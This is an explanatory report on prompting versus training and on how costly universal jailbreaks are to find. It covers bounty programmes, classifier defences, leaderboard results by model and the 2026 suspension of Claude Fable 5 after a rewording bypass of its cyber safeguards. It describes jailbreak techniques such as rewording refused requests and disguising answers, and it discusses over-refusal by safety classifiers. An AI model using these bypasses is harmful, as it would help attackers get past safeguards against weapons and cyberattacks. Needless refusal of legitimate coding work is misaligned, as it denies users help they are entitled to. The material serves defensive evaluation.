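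Official post-training uses far more data than a prompt can hold, so the researchers also gave both methods the same examples. With up to about 50 examples, Mistral 7B's first answers were equally good whether it read the examples in the context or was trained on them. Beyond that, only training kept improving them. Llama 3.1 8B did better with 3 to 30 examples in the context than when trained on them, and training needed at least 2,000 examples to match this.

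Training consistently worked better than prompting on follow-up questions, even though the training examples also contained only one question each. What the trained models learned about answering carried over to longer conversations. The models that were only given the examples in the prompt seem to have copied the format along with the style, and a second question did not fit that format.

### Rewriting a prompt against adjusting the weights

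Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared automatic prompt rewriting with reinforcement learning on six tasks. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times, scores the answers, and adjusts the weights to make the better-than-average ones more likely. GEPA leaves the weights alone and works in a loop:

1. It runs a prompt on a few tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
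2. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, it joins a pool of candidates.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one task.

This resembles how people copy and revise jailbreaks on forums, except that GEPA tests each new version to determine whether to keep it. Its rule for choosing which prompt to revise prevents one successful prompt from crowding out other ideas. On four of the tasks, this rule raised scores by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average score.

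The main comparison used Qwen3 8B, a small open model. A trial is one attempt at a task, including its evaluation.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO, 24,000 trials | GEPA | Trials used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Detailed output instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
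| Using an outside model without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks with far fewer trials. Its largest gains came on tasks where the model had to search for documents and an instruction could describe what to look for. For HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search was a single line. GEPA rewrote it to explain that the first search usually finds only one of the things the question is about, and that the next query should target what is missing.

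The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the prompt instead of the weights, because the two methods learned from different information. GRPO received only a score for each attempt, while GEPA also received feedback on why the attempt had failed. The researchers mostly used a form of GRPO that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, but they report a similar result when they trained all the model's weights.

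A follow-up study that shares GEPA's lead author is less favourable to prompts. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) write that optimising the context typically cannot match the gains from training. They alternated the two methods, rewriting the prompts every few training steps. From curves fitted to their results, they project that the combination would eventually reach 47.4% on predicting a program's output, against 43.0% for training alone, with 49.2% against 46.4% on mathematics and 25.0% against 17.3% on a hard version of HoVer. These projections are less certain than measured scores. Together, the two studies suggest that prompt rewriting works better with a small number of trials, while training can achieve better results given enough of them.

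### Cost, side effects and access

A prompt works only while someone keeps supplying it. A company can include a system prompt in every conversation, which makes it look permanent to users, but the company pays for the extra text each time. Automatic rewriting often makes prompts longer. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a prompt for reviewing another model's work from 358 to 1,599 tokens, for gains of 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points on two measures.

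If training costs C once, and a prompt adds t tokens to every use at a price of p per token, training becomes cheaper after

n = C/(t·p)

uses. Suppose training costs $1,000 and the prompt adds 1,000 tokens at $1 per million. Each use then costs an extra tenth of a cent, and the two methods cost the same after a million uses. Lin and colleagues point out that a provider can process a fixed prompt once and store the result. If this cut the price of those tokens by 90%, it would take ten million uses. A hobbyist will never get that far, but a popular chatbot might within a day.

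Training also has side effects that a prompt avoids. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone and then tried to train it on the hard version of HoVer. Its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained on mathematics by the combined method learned the new task nearly as well as one with no earlier training. Part of its adaptation to mathematics had come from the prompts, so its weights had changed less.

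A prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can have broad effects while it is in the context. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. A few sentences of trivia cut its score from 76% to 10%, and most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Instructions can be precise when a developer knows exactly which case to fix, as with Grok's surname. Training tends to generalise, which is useful when nobody can list the cases in advance, as with Zhao's follow-up questions, but was a nuisance with the goblins.

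A developer can undo a prompt by deleting it and undo training by restoring saved weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Restoring the weights also discards any improvements from the update, so removing one behaviour while keeping the rest usually requires training the model again.

Prompting and training differ most in the access they require. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2 without access to its weights, which OpenAI does not publish. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised the same average to 62.0. A user could paste those prompts into another company's model, but could not use an adjustment to Qwen's weights there. URIAL is an exception in practice because it needs a base model. Zhao and colleagues could try it on GPT-4 only because OpenAI had given them access to its base model through a research programme.

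### Whether prompts only elicit

Researchers often say that a prompt only elicits what a model already has. Whether this is true depends on what counts as new behaviour. If new behaviour means anything a model doesn't do by default, the claim is false, because almost every useful prompt creates some. If being able to follow a prompt counts as already having the behaviour, no experiment could refute the claim, because no prompted behaviour would ever count as new.

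A more useful test is whether the prompt has to supply the facts or methods that a behaviour depends on. The behaviour is elicited if a prompt can bring it out without them, and at least partly new if the model fails until the prompt includes them.

URIAL is a clear case of eliciting. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a text of 1,011 tokens can carry at most

1,011 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 15,100 bits,

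or about 1.9 kilobytes. The smaller Llama's 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Knowledge for answering 1,000 varied questions can't have come from the prompt, so it must have been in the weights. Zhao and colleagues found further signs that the examples mostly conveyed a style. Mistral 7B scored 6.94 on first answers when it read URIAL's three answers without their questions, almost the same as with both. When they replaced the answers with ones to quite different kinds of question, it scored 4.13, well below its score with no examples.

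The Grok incident was probably also a case of eliciting. The three lines that xAI blamed contained nothing antisemitic, so the antisemitic content must have come from the model's training or from posts on X.

Other results fit the claim less well. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write kernels, small programs that must suit a particular chip, for a new AMD processor. On average, its programs used 4.25% of the chip's capacity for processing many numbers at once. This rose to 16.33% when the model could look things up in technical manuals, and to 26.85% with a single prompt written by GEPA and no lookup. GEPA had drawn on compiler errors and relevant sections of the manuals to write the prompt, so it contained information about the chip that GPT-4o either lacked or could not use unaided. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a prompt for computer tasks from 5 lines to 195,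 adding exact file locations, error messages and fixes from earlier attempts, which no model could have known from pretraining.

Even in these cases, the model already knew how to read technical English and write code. The prompt gave it something to apply those skills to. Similarly, the large models that followed reversed labels in the experiments by Jerry Wei and colleagues already knew how to follow a pattern and applied that skill to new labels. None of these results shows a prompt creating a skill that the model had no basis for. GRPO beat GEPA only on competition mathematics, where the difficulty is mostly in the reasoning, with a gain of 10.7 points against 4.7. That is weak evidence, because the test has only 30 problems and the difference is about two of them. Failing to find a suitable prompt also doesn't prove that none exists.

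The claim separates prompts from training less sharply than it seems to. Lin and colleagues were testing the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues, which holds that post-training also mainly gives access to what a model learned in pretraining. Zhou's team had made a good assistant by training a base model on only 1,000 examples. The gap Zhao found on follow-up questions suggests that post-training does more than a short prompt, but it could be either adding abilities or bringing out existing ones more reliably.

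The distinction between prompting and training affects which safeguards can work for restricted subjects. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should make jailbreaks much less useful, but a user who finds the material elsewhere can still paste it into the context.

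## What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

A developer that can't make a model impossible to jailbreak may still be able to make jailbreaks harder to find. Someone who tries often enough will probably succeed eventually, so the important measure is how many hours, attempts or dollars the search takes. Since early 2025, developers and outside testers have measured this for universal jailbreaks. They focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training needs dependable answers about most of them.

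### The invited bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Anthropic built to guard Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and rewords the samples or combines them with known jailbreaks, and two classifiers train on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

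Anthropic tested a prototype defence through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the defence worked and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered. A language model graded each answer for relevant detail, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as one from a Claude model without safety training. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

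The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active person, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten questions, and none of the 113 reports met that standard. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

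Even the best reports mostly succeeded by exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. None of the successful reports used a well-known universal jailbreak. One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but a bug in the surrounding software had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

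The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a chatbot close to useless. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version covering only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and needed 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone. The same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when it covered the prototype's wider range of subjects. The participants who spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak attacked only the prototype. Sharma and colleagues tested the practical version only with automated jailbreaks and a sample of the bounty's prompts.

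### The public challenge

The Decoder reported that Anthropic also opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The demo had eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and VentureBeat described the challenge as beating every level with a single jailbreak.

The system held for five days. By the end, 339 active participants had made over 300,000 attempts to get past it. Four of them passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one had found a true universal jailbreak. The others may have needed several jailbreaks to pass every level.

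This success shows that even if a defence survives thousands of hours of invited testing, a similar one can fall within a week of opening to the public. The public system wasn't necessarily weaker than the prototype, because the challenge and the bounty used different questions.

### Cheaper classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports further attacks on the original design. Participants scattered a request across benign material, or had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. These jailbreaks also made the model less capable. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the second attack removed most of the ability an attacker would want from the model.

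Anthropic's solution was a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question. A second version used two stages to save computing power. A small classifier screened all traffic, and a larger one checked only the roughly 10% that the first flagged. Many false alarms were acceptable in the first stage because it did not refuse anything itself.

Paid testers attacked each system, this time with eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

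| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by half, but with so few finds, chance could account for much of the difference. At the old rate, testers would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The times also suggest that the single-classifier system was harder to jailbreak. On the older system, testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours by their own reports. They found only one on the single-classifier system, and it took 100 hours. Experts working outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage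 system too, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The first stage of the final version was a probe, a small calculation on activations the model already produces, which takes almost no extra computation. The whole system needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of Claude's traffic in a trial that ran alongside the normal service. In more than 1,700 hours, no tester found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. In about a year, Anthropic went from refusing nearly half of all traffic to refusing almost none, without making jailbreaks noticeably easier to find. All these figures come from Anthropic, which built the defence and set the tests.

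### From ten minutes to seven hours

Government testers have timed how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak in several companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The same kind of search took more than seven hours on the second system, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

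The difference is large, but it rests on one search of each system. If jailbreaks are found at random, at a constant average rate, two equally well-defended systems would produce a 40-fold gap in favour of the newer one only about 2% of the time, so the second system was probably harder to break. The exact ratio is much less certain, because one lucky or unlucky search could change it several-fold. The institute also presents the pair as an example of progress, and it found much less progress elsewhere.

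The time needed to find a universal jailbreak depends largely on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies (2025) gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, and some of their classifiers cover nothing else. Biology may also be easier to guard, since blocking a subject with few innocent uses inconveniences fewer people.

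More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, and those scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

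### Searching at random and with an expert

FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of the search in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and forums. Twenty-three of the blocks carry the harmful request, and the others modify it, add something around it or follow up on the model's reply. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

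The team tested 1,000 combinations that software drew at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose by hand. Both sets covered the 23 main techniques about evenly. The requests fell into five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain unless it succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, again requiring success on at least half, and tested those that passed on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72.

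The main results, from July 2026, count every combination that was universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations (of 500) | Estimated cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

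Finding a universal jailbreak costs more on Gemini than on Grok, mainly because a smaller share of combinations succeed. A random search needs about 16 combinations to find one on Grok and 56 on Gemini, so testing each combination cost very roughly $4 on Grok and $5 on Gemini.

For the two models on which the test found no universal jailbreak, the cost is a statistical lower limit. If 0.3% of random combinations were universal, a test of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out a rate slightly below 0.3%. It does make a rate like Gemini's very unlikely. Fable 5 achieved this result only weeks after it was withdrawn in June over a reported jailbreak.

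*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the results by describing the $58 attack as working in every domain. The technical report counts a jailbreak that works in only one domain, and the expert's combinations produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, though they had produced ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3. xAI had evidently improved Grok's defences in biology, while the other four domains stayed about as weak or became weaker. An attacker interested only in cyberattacks could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $24.

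### What the expert knew

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert had half as many combinations. The expert's combinations succeeded 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. On Gemini, a random searcher would test 56 combinations for each success, and the expert about two.

The expert's advantage came from knowing which techniques tend to work, learned through earlier trial and error on other systems. The expert did not adjust the combinations in response to the models during the test, and had not tailored them to any model or domain. The expert reused a few effective building blocks and left out others that turned out to make no difference or to reduce the success rate. Tensor Trust players likewise did better with attacks they had already received than with new ones.

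Experience helped most where the defences were already weak. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains, the success rates of the random and expert sets were very closely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.93). The expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently and did not discover new ones. On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's 500 combinations did no better than the random ones. One person chose the whole expert set, so another red-teamer might have done better or worse.

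The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and its collection of building blocks. Someone starting from nothing would first have to assemble both, which probably costs far more than $58. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating an attacker's total costs. They also leave out the expert's time, so they can't be used to judge whether hiring an expert would be cheaper than testing more combinations at random.

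FAR.AI probably missed some jailbreaks. Its staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the automatic graders had overlooked 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks badly damage a model's accuracy, so a few of FAR.AI's finds may be of little use to an attacker. Timm and colleagues reply that, in newer research, this damage disappears as models become more capable.

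Anthropic and FAR.AI also set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal, so their results can't be combined into a single scale of difficulty. A jailbreak that answered eight of Anthropic's ten bounty questions would not have qualified, but one that answered the same share of FAR.AI's 72 would have. Anthropic required a certain amount of detail relative to an unguarded model's answers, while FAR.AI set fixed minimum scores.

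### Attackers who adjust to the target

FAR.AI deliberately left out the most powerful search method, in which the attacker reads each refusal, changes the prompt and tries again. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has acknowledged that the test is not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues explain that repeating this search for every model and request would have cost too much. A single attacker with one target doesn't have that problem, and forum users and contest participants had revised their prompts this way from the start.

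OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much the omission matters. FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreak for it either. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when experts at the UK AI Security Institute attacked the model's cyber safeguards, they found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked over several turns when the model was acting as an agent.

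The institute had similar success with GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, summarises OpenAI's account of the tests. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as searching software for vulnerabilities and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI said it had reproduced the reported attacks and taken measures against them.

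These measures may partly explain why FAR.AI found nothing in the released model soon afterwards. Even so, the lower limit of $14,200 is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have to spend, because it applies only to someone who draws at random from FAR.AI's fixed collection. If an expert charges $200 an hour and needs five hours, the search costs $1,000.

Defenders can spend much more. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 per hour, that would cost more than $1 million. The company planned to continue this testing after release, and to reproduce and fix jailbreaks as people reported them. Defenders have to look for every serious weakness because an attacker needs only one. But when a fix stops a jailbreak, the attacker has to pay for another search.

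Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker compares models on 17 tests, from prompt injection to ideological bias. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a fixed list of prompts could miss. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the safeguards weaken or whether the best-defended models are affected. To find out whether they weaken because of the number of attempts or because the attacker learns from refusals, a tester would have to compare repeated fixed prompts with the same number of prompts revised after each reply.

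## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak. The model went offline three days after its release because of a much smaller finding, that a change of wording got it to do security work it had refused. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether this was dangerous.

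### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order calling for voluntary government oversight of powerful AI models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials later complained that Anthropic had not waited for the clearinghouse that could have approved the release, which the government had not yet set up. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), however, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the release date several times and the government had not objected.

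On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' report of a way around some of Fable's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

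Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model.

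US export controls count giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export, even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

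Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What the researchers had done

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former government cybersecurity adviser, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her account. The researchers gave Fable software with security flaws and asked it to look for them, but Fable refused. When they presented the work as an ordinary programming task, it complied. They then turned its output into test scripts by hand. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* adds that some of the flaws were already known and that the researchers had planted others.

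In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the results as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In a longer account on 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This matters because Anthropic tries to block exploit development.

The safeguard failed where harmless and restricted work overlap. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a tool that is good at repairs is also useful for finding weaknesses to attack. In July, Anthropic published a list that drew fine distinctions between these tasks. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign. Finding flaws that other models can find is "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers often block anyway to be safe. Finding flaws that other widely available models would miss is high-risk, and Fable should refuse. The same request could fall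 into any of these categories, depending on the code that comes with it, and a classifier can't easily tell how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

### The dispute

Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It added that if the whole industry recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

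Officials were unconvinced, and Fortune (2026) reports that they believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a comparable threat, because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Anthropic was therefore judging the finding by what the model had produced, while the government was also concerned about what the model could do without its safeguards.

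Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the software flaws Amazon reported, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. It doesn't establish what the technique could have achieved on harder code, because a test that weaker models can fully solve can't show whether a stronger model would have solved harder problems. Mythos's unusual strength is finding several vulnerabilities and combining them into an attack without human help. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos, but its 30 June account includes no results for harder flaws. The government's public case was weaker still. Anthropic said the government's directive gave no specific details of the concern. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this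 with the company.

Nolan reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X that weekend. Sacks said that a highly credible partner trusted by both sides had identified the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible.

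Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls. It had more than 40 signatures by the Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving fast. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris also called on the government to lift the controls, because defenders need to find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

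Stamos and Sacks were partly answering different questions. Even if the technique gave attackers almost nothing, the government could reasonably have wanted a short pause to check. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. But such a pause needs a standard for when to end it, and there was none. Amodei had also added to the concern about jailbreaks by saying in 2023, according to The Decoder, that one could be "life or death" if it got past safeguards in areas such as biology.

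The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors, after the company declined contract terms that would have allowed use for "all lawful purposes". Sacks denied any connection. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had also annoyed the administration, which regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

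### The cost of the repair

Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix this weakness and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore too pessimistic about blocking the specific technique, but right that a fix would make the model worse for defenders. Users had complained about the model's restrictions even before the change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

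Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags. Even a small increase could affect many people, because ordinary programming requests far outnumber attacks. For example, if a million coding requests included 100 attempts to use the technique, a classifier that stopped 99% of the attempts would block 99. If it also flagged an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, about 5,000 of those would fail, or about 50 for every attack it stopped.

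The 99% figure also applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other ways of disguising the same request. GPT-3.5's November 2023 update stopped familiar jailbreaks until people reworded them. Repeated tries could still get past the classifier. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and it monitors use of the model for signs of abuse.

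Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found in its own tests can find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The repair may therefore have taken little away from a user who wanted what was in Amazon's report. It would mainly help against someone who used the technique to look for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, a possibility Amazon's report left open.

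According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department had issued the directive and judged the safeguards inadequate, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists viewed them more favourably.

### Two severity scales

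During the dispute, the company and the government both used the word "jailbreak", which covers anything from one unwanted answer to the loss of every safeguard. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) expresses such differences by rating each flaw from 0 to 10, so that companies can decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for jailbreaks from two decades of experience with such systems. Ratings are arguably needed more for jailbreaks, because a developer that can't eliminate them has to decide which ones to deal with first.

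At least one scale already existed. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI, says it uses its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework to sort hundreds of submissions a month. In July Anthropic published its own draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, prepared with partners including Amazon. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

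The draft adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

If the gain over existing tools is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could fix the weakness soon.

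Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft, as Tom's Hardware points out, but scores each of its four factors from 0 to 3.

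| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no improvement on existing models and tools | similar to the model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | one specific action or target | at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | needs steering by a highly skilled person | a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | anyone can look it up |

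The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but a developer can deal with it through its usual policies and security procedures. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so any scores for the Fable finding are provisional.

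### Scoring the Fable finding

The definitions give quite different results depending on whose account of the facts is correct.

| Factor | On Anthropic's account | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, since weaker models did the same | above 0, and 3 if the technique gave full access to Mythos's abilities |
| Capability scope | low, since it unlocked one kind of routine security work | higher, but 3 only if it also worked for an unrelated kind of attack |
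| Ease of deployment | low to middling, since the wording was simple but several steps were manual | the same, unless the model could have done those steps itself |
| Ease of discovery | high, since the wording was ordinary | high |
| Final rating | lowest | anything from moderate to critical |

According to both accounts, the technique was easy to discover. Anthropic had tried to reassure officials by telling them that the jailbreak was relatively simple. On the Forum's scale, however, a simple technique makes a jailbreak more serious, because more people can find and use it. Simplicity supports the company's case only if it describes the results, meaning that any good model could have found the same flaws.

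The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about capability gain, which a test could measure. Testers would need software containing flaws that Mythos 5 reliably finds without safeguards and that weaker models miss. They would then use the reported technique to ask Fable 5 to find flaws in the same software. If Fable 5 found no more flaws than Opus 4.8, the gain would be zero and Anthropic would be right. If it found as many as Mythos 5, the gain would be 3, and the government's alarm would look justified even though every flaw in Amazon's report was minor.

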